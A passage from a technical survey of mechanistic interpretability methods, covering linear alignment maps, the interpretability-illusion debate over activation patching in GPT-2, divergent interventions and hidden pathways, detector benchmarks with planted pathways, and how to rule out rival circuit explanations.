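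Linear methods have also worked well in practice. Geiger, Harding and Icard list studies that used them to find variables for arithmetic, sentiment, grammar, factual recall and game playing. In 2025 they knew of no case in which an ordinary pretrained language model stored a causal variable non-linearly. But nearly all these studies searched only for linear codes, so they were unlikely to find any other kind.

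Some smaller networks are clear exceptions. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe recurrent networks (which read a sequence one item at a time) that had learned to repeat lists of symbols. They store each symbol as a vector whose direction gives the symbol and whose size gives its position. With sizes chosen for illustration, suppose the first symbol has size 1, the second 0.1 and the third 0.01. The list A, B, A then gives a total of 1.01 in the A direction and 0.1 in the B direction. To change only the third symbol to B, the A total must fall to 1 and the B total must rise to 0.11. The network clearly stores the third symbol, but no fixed direction holds it, so a rotation can't isolate it for swapping.

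Other apparent exceptions depend on what "linear" means. Language models represent the days of the week in a circle, which Sutter and colleagues cite as evidence against linear encoding. But a circle lies in a plane, and a researcher can find that plane with a rotation and swap the values along both of its directions together. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore count such circles as linear features with more than one dimension. Sutter and colleagues also mention a proposal to define linearity by whether features can be added and scaled, however many dimensions they occupy.

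*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) builds the restriction into its definition of a network's representations, which combines causal abstraction with linear maps that never increase the norm of an activation vector. Such a map can't magnify tiny differences, like those that preserved the first object's identity in the equality network. The paper also points out that the same network and algorithm can have several valid alignment maps.

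Linear maps can also give misleading results. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, they sometimes achieved a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the map was doing part of the task. The experiment with known algorithms is good evidence that rotations can distinguish rival explanations, but its design favoured rotations because the team had trained the networks to keep the variables in particular neurons. If a network used a code like the one for lists of symbols, a test limited to rotations could reject the correct algorithm.

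### Trading accuracy against complexity

Researchers could instead allow complicated maps but count the complexity against them. In a similar debate over probes, researchers proposed using random-label controls, reporting accuracy at each level of complexity, and penalising a probe for the information needed to specify it. Sutter and colleagues say that debate was never resolved, and they see no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complicated map.

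Complexity has no single measure, which is part of the problem. A RevNet can have more layers or wider ones, and the researcher can let each variable take up more of the translated list. In the equality experiments, wider layers and more space per variable both raised IIA. Two researchers who measured complexity differently could prefer different maps, and so different algorithms.

A full curve is still more informative than a single score. Someone who saw only the eight-layer results for the largest Pythia model would find no difference between a random model and a trained one. But the change in how simple a map can be is evidence that training reorganised the model's states in a way that suits the algorithm. Comparing trained and random models also doesn't require deciding how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map.

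Another check is to compare the map's complexity with that of the algorithm it is meant to reveal. The equality circuit has three rules, but the lookup table in the proof needs an entry for each of 240 mixed pairs at a single layer. When a map is much more complicated than the algorithm, the map, rather than the network, could easily be carrying out the algorithm. But a rotation of a large layer also contains many numbers, so counting numbers alone would be a poor test.

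Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. Researchers who have reason to think that the features they want are linear can use only linear maps, and others have to investigate the trade-off. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear hypothesis because linear maps followed the model's performance more closely in their results, but they say they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument.

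### Controlling a fixed task and predicting new cases

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and see its proof as useful, because it gives a recipe for controlling a network in terms people understand, such as "make it treat the first pair as different". The interventions also let a researcher change one variable and leave the others alone. If explaining a behaviour means knowing what would change it, and the behaviour is one precisely defined task, Geiger, Harding and Icard think it is hard to ask for more. They are therefore inclined to say that even the rewired circuit implements the original algorithm. But they add that an intervention may be too complicated to calculate or carry out.

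This position is consistent, but it changes what the explanation is about. In the original circuit, "if B1 had been 0, the output would have been 0" describes what happens when someone sets one variable without changing the wiring. In the rewired circuit, it describes a combined operation on D1 and D2, designed by someone who already knew the algorithm. The counterfactual about this operation is true, but most people told that D1 was the circuit's answer about the first pair would think of the simpler counterfactual about D1, which is still false.

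Geiger, Harding and Icard recognise the intuition that the rewired circuit doesn't really use the original algorithm, and they attribute it to an interest in new cases. Suppose a child can solve the equality task with one pair of shapes and one pair of faces. If she does this by comparing the two items in each pair and then comparing the answers, she should also manage a pair of shapes and a pair of arrows, as long as she can tell up from down, because she only has to treat the arrows as new values of A3 and A4. If she fails, the algorithm was not a good description of her ability, however well it fitted the original task.

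A lookup table that covers sixteen inputs makes no prediction about a seventeenth, because someone would have to work out the algorithm's answer before adding an entry for it. A rotation applies the same weighted sums to any activations, including those for untried inputs, so it makes predictions that can turn out to be wrong. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models would behave on altered versions of a task.

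This gives a better reason for limiting maps than a general belief that networks are linear. When an explanation has to cover new cases, Geiger, Harding and Icard want the map to pick out states that the system itself uses to process unfamiliar inputs. They think that identifying those states will require knowing how the system learns, and that the right restriction may differ between brains and artificial networks.

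## Checking that an intervention uses the network's own pathways

Restricting alignment maps to rotations rules out the lookup table, but it doesn't guarantee that a swap tests what the network normally does. A swap joins part of one set of activations to part of another, and the result may be a state that no ordinary input produces. If the network's output from that state matches the prediction, the match may come from a pathway that does nothing on ordinary inputs.

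### Outside the natural range

A network's natural range is the set of activations it produces on ordinary inputs without intervention. Researchers call states outside this range divergent. The hand-built equality network shows how divergent states can mislead. Its output is y = ReLU(|s − t| − 0.99(s + t)), where s = h₁ + h₂ and t = h₃ + h₄. Each sum is 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a differing one, and only an output of 0 means "yes".

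Suppose the second pair differs, so t = 1, and someone forces h₁ to a large value while h₂ is 0. For any s above 1, the expression inside the outer ReLU is:

(s − 1) − 0.99(s + 1) = 0.01s − 1.99

This is positive when s is above 199. At s = 200 the output is 0.01, the network's usual "no". But h₁ and h₂ are unequal, so the alignment map gives B1 = 0. B2 is also 0, so the circuit predicts "yes". This prediction is wrong even though every rule after h₁ is unchanged and the circuit correctly predicts the result of every swap between real inputs.

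The same run could also support a false account. Someone who thinks the network outputs "no" whenever the first pair differs would get the "no" they expected, even though the network outputs "yes" on every ordinary input where both pairs differ. We can't detect the problem just from how far a value is from the natural range, because s = 100 is also far outside it and still produces the "yes" expected from the circuit.

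Geiger, Harding and Icard note that constructive abstraction covers only interventions limited by what happens on real inputs. Swaps of h₁ and h₂ in the equality network meet this limit because any first pair can occur with any second pair, so some input would have produced the swapped state anyway. In a language model, there is rarely a guarantee that any input would produce the state that results from a swap along one direction.

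### A swap that opens an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a tiny network in which such a swap goes wrong. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values and adds them up with weights 0, 2 and 1:

- h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x
- y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The output does not depend on h₁, so h₁ is disconnected. The output would change if h₂ did, but h₂ is always 0, so h₂ is dormant. The input affects the output only through h₃.

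Next, we patch along the diagonal direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The hidden values are (5, 0, 5) in the source and (1, 0, 1) in the base. The swap gives the base the source's score along the diagonal by adding 2 to both h₁ and h₂, which produces (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if x had been changed to 5, but h₃ is still 1.

If h₁ is plotted horizontally and h₂ vertically, all natural states lie on the horizontal axis. The source and the base therefore differ only in h₁, but the swap can move the base only along the diagonal, so it changes h₂ as well. This means a direction can pass an interchange test by combining a component that varies with the input but doesn't affect the output with one that affects the output but never varies in natural states.

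Makelov and colleagues then looked for this in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with "Mary" instead of "John". They used distributed alignment search to find one direction in the second step of layer 8 for the order of the names. Earlier research had found that this step contributes little to the task. The step expands the running list of 768 numbers into 3,072 neurons and compresses the result back to 768, so at least 2,304 directions among the neurons have no effect on later steps.

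Patching along the direction removed 46.7 per cent of the margin between the two names. When the team took out the disconnected part of the direction, the effect fell to 13.5 per cent. Patching all 3,072 neurons together slightly increased the margin. For comparison, the team found a direction in the residual stream after the same layer that removed 140.7 per cent of the margin, enough to reverse the preference on average. It still removed 127.5 per cent after they took out the part that the main name-copying heads can't read. They recommend searching in the residual stream because, at a given token, no earlier result can bypass it.

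The same problem affects edits to facts. Makelov and colleagues found directions that changed the location GPT-2 XL gave for a landmark, but the effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part of each direction. They also showed that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a common method of editing a fact in the weights. This helps explain why editing can succeed in layers that don't seem to store the fact, since the edit may activate a dormant pathway there.

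### The dispute over the illusion

Makelov and colleagues call such results an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the directions along which inputs make the activations vary can include components that later weights ignore. In the tiny network, for example, natural states vary along (1, 0, 1), which includes the disconnected h₁. A direction with a disconnected part may therefore still be a good one.

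To show this, they applied the test to h₃ itself. The direction (0, 0, 1) is the sum of two parts, (0, −0.4, 0.8) and (0, 0.4, 0.2). The first has no effect on the output because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. When they patched from 5 into 1 using only the second part, the output was 1.8 instead of 5. The direction kept only 20 per cent of its effect, so it would fail the test.

However, this calculation leaves the second part at its shortened length. A swap normally uses a direction of length 1, and stretching (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length brings the output back to 5. But the diagonal direction also gives 5 when treated the same way, because the output depends on only one combination of the three hidden values. The test therefore can't distinguish the good direction from the bad one in a network this small.

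Both teams recognise that the tiny network is ambiguous in another way. If we describe its hidden values in rotated coordinates, the diagonal direction carries x to the output, and the other two directions are disconnected and dormant. Wu and colleagues compare this to computing x as x − x + x, which copies the input in two ways. Makelov and colleagues reply that an equivalent redescription of GPT-2 would have to mix the neurons of one step with the residual stream, although these parts seem to do different jobs.

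Wu and colleagues also think the GPT-2 evidence is weak. Patching along the disputed direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. A tiny change in probability can also remove a large share of the margin. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, and the wrong name has all the remaining probability, the margin halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so a single component that removes half the margin matters even if it rarely changes the answer.

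Wu and colleagues object that the search in the fact experiment trained and tested the direction on the same pair of facts. Such a direction may only make the model return the source's answer. This is a fair criticism of the experiment as evidence about how models recall facts, but it doesn't apply to the name task, where the team tested directions on new names, places and sentence patterns.

The best evidence for Makelov and colleagues' view comes from a layer with random weights. They found a direction among its neurons and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. This reduced the margin even more than the original direction had, although an untrained layer can't have learned to represent the order of the names. Wu and colleagues are right that a disconnected part doesn't prove an error, but a successful patch in a layer like this is poor evidence that the layer takes part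 in the task.

### Harmless and harmful divergence

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines how often interventions leave the natural range. It starts with a simple case in which the natural states of two neurons fill a disc of radius r around zero. One input gives (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). Copying the first neuron's value from the first input into the second gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. Each neuron's value is normal, but the combination never occurs naturally. The paper proves that enough swaps of this kind will leave any natural range except a box with its sides parallel to the axes.

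They then tested three methods on real models: adding an average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search. With all three, the altered states differed from natural ones by more than natural states differed from one another.

Some of this divergence is harmless. If later computations ignore a direction, moving along it changes nothing they produce. Harm arises when the altered state activates a hidden pathway, which is any unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention. Grant and colleagues give an example with four activations, a to d, and three units:

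- u₁ = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
- u₂ = ReLU(b − 0.5)
- u₃ = ReLU(a + b − c − d)

The network outputs class A if its units' values add up to more than zero, and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. On average, the A states differ from the B states by (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the intervention adds this difference to a B state to turn it into an A state.

| State | a, b, c, d | u₁, u₂, u₃ | Class |
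|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |
| Second A | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 | A |
| First B | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| Second B | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| First B, altered | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | A |
| Second B, altered | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |

The intervention works on both B states, but on the first it works entirely through u₃, which is zero in every natural state. Someone who checked only the final class would mistake the first result for evidence about how the network recognises A.

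Grant and colleagues point out that moving the altered state to the nearest mixture of natural A states removes the effect, and they take this as confirmation that divergence caused the effect. The same correction also removes the effect for the second B state, where u₁ was the only active unit and had a value it has naturally. So u₁ can have a natural value even when the combination of activations producing it is not natural.

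A test can also miss some effects of a hidden pathway. In an extended version of the example, another input from the context can push the network towards a third class, C. When this input is 0.9, no natural state leads to C, but the altered first B state does. When it is 0.5, the altered state still gives A, so a test at that value alone would make the intervention look safe.

Whether a hidden pathway matters depends on the claim. It matters for the claim that the model normally refuses because of a refusal score, but someone who only wants to raise that score to prevent harmful answers may not care which route the effect takes, as long as the effect is reliable.

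To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues added a penalty to distributed alignment search. The penalty pulls each altered state towards the average of natural states with the intended values of the high-level variables. In a language model with 7 billion weights, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). They warn that reducing divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it, and say they have no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

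### Common checks on divergence

Researchers have started to report divergence anyway. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes interventions that changed Gemma 3's stated confidence. The same interventions at the next token caused a similar amount of divergence but had a markedly different effect on stated confidence. This makes general disruption an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't exclude a hidden pathway that starts at the first of these tokens and not at the second.

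The software library *reward-lens* (2026) tries to classify each patch automatically. It computes the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a state is from the natural average relative to how much natural states vary in each direction. If the distance is above 2, the library labels the patch harmful when its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in score, and harmless otherwise. But a genuinely successful patch can also have a large effect. The distance threshold also seems too low. If 768 activations followed the bell-shaped distribution that the library assumes, a typical natural state would have a distance of about 28.

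### Planting pathways to test the detectors

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions used a hidden pathway, so there is no way to check whether a detector is right. To make checking possible, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models: Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 small, and Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion weights. The models had to choose "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", or "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that".

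Each planted unit computes a sum of a later layer's inputs, using fixed weights, and becomes active only if the sum exceeds a threshold. Liu and Chen set the threshold above the highest sum on any of their prompts, so the units stayed inactive on all of them and didn't change the models' answers. An intervention that pushed the sum over the threshold activated the unit, which could then affect the answer.

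The pathways took four forms. Some used new units, some drove one existing neuron, and some spread the same push over 64 neurons. The fourth and hardest form spread the push over 128 neurons and kept each one within its natural range, so that only the combination of activations was unnatural, as in the corner outside the disc.

Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions and could rerun each one with the planted pathways switched off. If an intervention produced the intended answer with the pathways on but not with them off, they labelled it a wrong-mechanism success.

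They scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Suppose two wrong-mechanism successes score 7 and 4, and three genuine ones score 5, 3 and 2. The wrong-mechanism success scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Below 0.5, the detector tends to score genuine successes higher than wrong-mechanism ones.

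Two of the detectors measure how far the altered state is from natural ones. One uses the distance to the nearest natural state, and the other, local PCA, uses the distance to a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest. Neither scored above 0.62 for any model, task or type of pathway. On the pronoun task they scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural states than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that with a planted pathway, a small, ordinary-looking alteration is enough to change the decision, whereas a genuine success often needs a larger one.

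### Clamping the later neurons

Their own detector looks at what happens after the intervention:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and record the range of each later neuron, separately for each answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1 per cent at either end.
2. Run the intervention and note the answer and the margin between the two possible answers.
3. Run it again, but hold every later neuron within its natural range for that answer.
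4. Divide the margin lost by the model's typical margin on natural prompts.

For example, if the margin falls from 4 to −1 and the typical margin is 5, the score is 1. Divergence that has no effect on later layers scores 0, because clamping then changes nothing.

The test would catch the failure in the equality network. With s = 200 and t = 1, the four units of the second hidden layer are 199, 0, 200 and 1. On natural inputs with the answer "no", each unit is between 0 and 1. Clamping each unit to that range gives 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the output becomes ReLU(1 − 0.99 − 0.99) = 0, which means "yes". The unexpected "no" therefore depended on unnatural values. But no input produces the combination 1, 0, 1, 1 either, and clamping each unit separately can't detect that.

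The results for language models show the same strength and weakness. This table gives the range of AUROCs across models and tasks, counting only successful interventions.

| Detector | Pathway visible in single neurons | Every neuron within its range |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest natural state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Local PCA | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
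| Clamping | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Clamping after a move towards natural combinations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Liu and Chen treat the first column of results partly as a sanity check, since clamping a new unit to zero is almost the same as switching off the planted pathway. The second column is more informative. Simple clamping did well there only for GPT-2 on "is" and "are", and scored 0.70 or less everywhere else. The version in the last row, which first moves each layer's activations towards combinations seen in similar natural runs, scored 0.73 to 0.85 on both Pythia models but only 0.48 for Qwen on pronouns. No available detector is therefore reliable for this kind of pathway.

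### Searches that find the shortcut

Searching for the most effective direction makes hidden pathways more of a problem, because the search favours any direction that produces the predicted answer, however the network reaches it. Liu and Chen trained distributed alignment search on models that contained planted pathways of the three more visible kinds. On the pronoun task, these pathways supplied more than half the margin in 81 to 100 per cent of the successes. The share was lower for "is" and "are", where the model's own signal is strong, at 0.2 to 7 per cent in GPT-2 but 47 to 76 per cent in Qwen.

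They also kept the search out of the directions where the genuine signal was strongest. On pronouns in GPT-2, the search still succeeded on 12 to 26 per cent of examples, and every success relied mainly on a planted pathway. A high IIA in such a model would be weak evidence of how the model normally chooses a pronoun.

In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut the share of the unrestricted search's pronoun successes that relied on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5 per cent. The success rate fell only from 94–98 to 87–89 per cent. When Liu and Chen applied the penalty to the restricted search, successes became rarer, but at least 92 per cent of them still relied on the planted pathways. The penalty can steer a search towards the genuine mechanism only if the search is allowed to use that mechanism.

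### What happens in unmodified models

Planting pathways in a model can't establish how often interventions go wrong in practice, so Liu and Chen ran the clamping test on the four models without any additions. They counted the successful interventions that lost more than a typical natural margin. For standard interventions, including unrestricted distributed alignment search, the share was at most 0.8 per cent in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and zero in Qwen.

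Even the interventions found by restricted searches mostly passed the clamping test. In Pythia-6.9B, a search that could use neither the direction of greatest variation nor the direction found by an ordinary search still succeeded on 24 to 33 per cent of examples, depending on the task. None of its 2,232 successes failed the test. This supports Wu and colleagues' side of the dispute, because it suggests that the genuine signal extends beyond a few main directions and that a second working direction need not be an illusion.

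Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With the same restriction, 49 of 154 successes on "is" and "are" and 10 of 71 on pronouns lost more than a typical margin under clamping. All 59 came from interventions at the last token that drove normally active neurons outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because they can't confirm the cause without a planted pathway. Clamping can also exaggerate the loss if later layers react to it, as in self-repair.

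The low rates elsewhere show only that standard interventions on these tasks rarely depend on single neurons with unnatural values. The interventions could depend on unnatural combinations of values far more often without the test detecting it. When Liu and Chen applied the same count to the models with planted pathways, it caught 80 to 94 per cent of the wrong-mechanism successes that were visible in single neurons, but at most 2.6 per cent of those in which every neuron stayed within its range. The test also clamps neurons only at the last token and doesn't cover pathways that run through attention.

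## Ruling out rival explanations

A causal model can predict the result of every swap, through a simple alignment map and with no sign of a hidden pathway, while a different causal model of the same network does just as well. Researchers can't discover this by testing only one model. To count the rivals, they have to list them, which is possible only for very small networks.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

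In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to output 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match, the reverse of same(x, y). The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. An explanation had to include both the logical steps the network performs and where in the network each step happens.

The team first deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination and found 85 remaining parts, or circuits, that still gave all the right answers by themselves. They then looked for readings of each circuit, meaning ways to assign a logical step such as "and" or "or" to every neuron so that the steps fit the activations on ordinary inputs. The circuits had an average of 535.8 readings each, or 45,543 in total.

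It may seem odd that one circuit can have several readings. Here is an even smaller network, made up for illustration, with inputs a and b:

- h₁ = a + b
- h₂ = ReLU(2a + 2b − 1)
- y = 3h₁ − 2h₂

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Suppose we count h₁ as "on" above 0.5 and h₂ as "on" above 2. Then h₁ means "at least one input is 1", h₂ means "both are 1", and the network outputs 1 when h₁ is on and h₂ is off. If we instead set the thresholds to 1.5 for h₁ and 0.5 for h₂, the two meanings are swapped, and the network outputs 1 when h₂ is on and h₁ is off. Both readings fit the network's behavior on every ordinary input.

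Setting h₁ to 0 while keeping h₂ at 1 distinguishes the two readings. The output should be 0 if h₁ means "at least one" and 1 if h₁ means "both". The actual value of y is −2, which counts as 0 and so matches the first reading.

So interventions can eliminate rival explanations, but they did not eliminate all of them in the trained network. When Méloux and colleagues started from algorithms instead of locations in the network, they required perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). They tested only two algorithms, although 56 formulas of the permitted depth perform the task, and found 159 ways to place them in the network with perfect IIA, including at least one for each algorithm.

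The team repeated both searches on networks trained on various logical tasks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one reading. The reading counts are underestimates, because the team skipped the largest circuits and never assigned a step to several neurons at once. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four tasks.

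These numbers partly reflect a strict definition of a rival, since Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. If a network works out a value in one layer and copies it into the next, most people would say that both layers hold it. The finding that two different algorithms both fit perfectly is harder to dismiss.

### Rivals in language models

Researchers can test every part of one explanation of a language model, even though nobody can list every possible explanation. The interpretability company Goodfire showed that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) later asked how many neurons such a demonstration needs, using smaller models and different neurons.

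Each of Yavuz's questions takes two steps, such as from a film to its hero and from the hero to his enemy. Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each question and overwrote them with the values they had when the model was asked only the first step ("Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?"). In Qwen3-1.7B, this made the model prefer the first step's answer on 10 of 11 questions, while overwriting 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 and found that four neurons were enough for the *Lion King* question.

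Two subsets with no neurons in common could often each change the model's preference. This happened on 3 of the 10 questions where the full group worked in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. A researcher who found only one of these subsets could easily have reported it as the mechanism. Separate subsets seemed more common when the model was less sure of its answer, but Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after looking at some of the results.

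We have a general reason to expect rivals in large networks. Forty connections have about a trillion subsets, each with some total effect on the output. These totals fall within a limited range, so some must nearly coincide. If the model's answer leads by a clear margin, a small difference between totals won't change it. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) turns this argument into a proof that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour.

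Researchers disagree about whether such circuits are different explanations. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a task where the model is given "A B C D", later "A B C", and must continue with D. They varied only how common the words were. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million weights, a shared core achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The same tests did find a difference in small networks that the team had trained to use two separate rules. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search returns one circuit from a class of interchangeable ones.

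Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran a standard circuit search on GPT-2 small for the task of choosing "Mary" over "John", using thousands of combinations of settings, all from published software. Mahale then converted each circuit into a short statement of which layers matter most and how widely the computation is spread. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour mainly in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late ones. The circuits also behaved alike hardly more often than chance, so they were not interchangeable.

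The two studies are compatible. Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed, while Mahale also changed how the search removes connections and how it measures success, so the circuits met different standards. Using the same measure of success reduced disagreement most in Mahale's study, but 59.4 per cent of pairs still disagreed. Mahale's statements are crude, and the study covers one model and one task. Even so, a claim that a class of circuits is interchangeable needs a test like Makou and colleagues', and the claim may hold only for one search method.

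### Whether there has to be one explanation

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* discusses several responses, one of which is to tighten the criteria until only one explanation remains. Preferring the simplest explanation is an obvious way to do this, but simplicity did not single one out in the paper's experiments, and rejecting a different algorithm because it needs one more neuron seems arbitrary.

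*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the problem more precise. Suppose a researcher chooses a set of questions about a network, such as what it would output after various swaps. The error of an explanation e is then:

L(e) = average, over the questions, of the difference between e's answer and the network's

If the questions are swaps and each answer is either right or wrong, IIA is 1 − L. An explanation is unique if no other candidate has an equally low L. When one of the candidates answers everything correctly, dropping questions can't break ties and may create more, so the way to break them is to ask more or better questions or allow fewer candidates. Allowing fewer is legitimate if the researcher discloses it, because readers can then see that uniqueness was partly an assumption. The paper also argues that someone who believes a network has one true algorithm has the most reason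 to care about uniqueness, since evidence that fits several algorithms can't be used to tell which one is true.

Another response is to accept a class of equivalent explanations instead of choosing one. Physicists do this in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. To do the same for networks, researchers need to know when two explanations are equivalent. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

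The paper turns this into a test that doesn't require knowing either interpretation. The test starts with two networks, M and N, and creates variants of each by altering components that don't affect the behaviour. It then checks whether M's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of N, and does the same for N. If M and N work differently, each should nearly always be closer to its own variant, and the score is 0. If nothing distinguishes them, this should happen about half the time, and the score is 1.

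The researchers tried this on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting networks and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. For the "Mary" task, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. The method still needs someone to identify which components don't matter, and Mahale's results suggest that this step isn't neutral.

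The third response is to judge each explanation by whether it helps people predict and control the network, instead of asking which one is true. Méloux and colleagues point out that Wu and colleagues gave this response when they defended distributed alignment search (DAS) against the charge of illusion.

How many rival explanations a researcher needs to rule out depends on the claim. If all the surviving explanations imply that the output would change when B1 changes, the researcher can claim that without choosing between them. But if some of them don't include B1, the researcher can't claim that the network compares the first pair and then uses the answer. So it makes sense to report all the surviving explanations and claim only what they have in common.

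### How sure a score is

Rivals are one source of doubt about a result, and chance is another. Researchers usually test a sample of swaps and report one number, which could be too high by luck. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats that number as an estimate. The researcher states which inputs and interventions the claim covers, draws tests from them at random, and gives each test a score from 0 to 1. If the researcher fixes the number of tests, n, in advance, the average score in the sample is within this distance of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ:

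√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

For 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05. A margin of 0.05 either way then takes 738 tests.

In practice, people check the results after, say, 100 tests, check again after 500, and stop when they are satisfied. Each check is another chance for a lucky run to mislead them. Asiaee's simplest remedy replaces the error allowance δ after the nth test with δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²). These smaller allowances add up to δ over all n, so the guarantee holds however often someone checks.

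Asiaee applied this to a circuit of 13 attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to choose "Mary". Each test restored the heads' normal activations in a corrupted run and measured what fraction of the lost margin was recovered. For example, if the margin is 3 normally, −1 after corruption and 2.8 after restoration, the recovery is 3.8/4, or 0.95. The average recovery was 0.972. After 1,875 tests, the formula with δₙ gives a margin of error of 0.072, which is just enough to certify that the true recovery is at least 0.90. Fixing the number of tests in advance would have given the same margin of error after about 356 tests.

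A more efficient method needed only 102 tests, even with the results checked any number of times along the way. For each possible value of the true average, a program starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on whether the next score will be higher or lower. If that value is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5 per cent. The program can therefore rule out any value at which it reaches 20 units. When the scores vary little, as they did here, it reaches 20 units quickly at the wrong values.

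The certificate does not rule out rival explanations, since circuits with 3, 7, 9 and 11 heads also passed the 0.90 threshold, after 104 to 118 tests. Asiaee says that the method addresses how well a sample estimates a quantity, not whether the explanation captures the right causal structure. The certificate also covers only the stated interventions. A simplified version of an image-recognition network agreed with the original on 99 per cent of tests when each unit had a one-in-ten chance of being swapped, but on only 69 per cent when the chance was one in two.

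To rule out a rival explanation, a researcher has to name it and design a test that could show it to be false. Yavuz found that setting 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced the model's preference for the right capital city by 27 per cent, and the effect carried over to new questions. Setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect, which ruled out the idea that any 12 neurons would do. These results could mean that the selected neurons carry information about capitals, or that they supply a constant signal the model needs whatever the question is. Yavuz tested this by replacing the neurons' values with their values from questions about other capitals, and almost nothing changed. The values hardly varied between questions, so the constant signal was the better explanation.

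### What new inputs can decide

Rival explanations that make the same predictions for familiar inputs may make different predictions for new ones. For example, the child who learned the equality task with faces can be tested with arrows. If she fails, Geiger and colleagues would conclude that her state for the second pair represents sameness within a limited domain at best. Trials with faces couldn't have shown this, because a child whose state registered only matching expressions would pass them all.

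For the same reason, it helps to find the parts a network itself uses. Suppose its answer depends on the second pair only through B2. When the network is given arrows, its answer should be right if they put B2 into the correct state, which a researcher can check directly. An arbitrary map gives no such guidance. Even a linear search such as DAS could select directions that carry a variable only for the inputs used in the search. Geiger and colleagues note that this risk grows as search methods become more powerful.

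### Predicting when a model will be wrong

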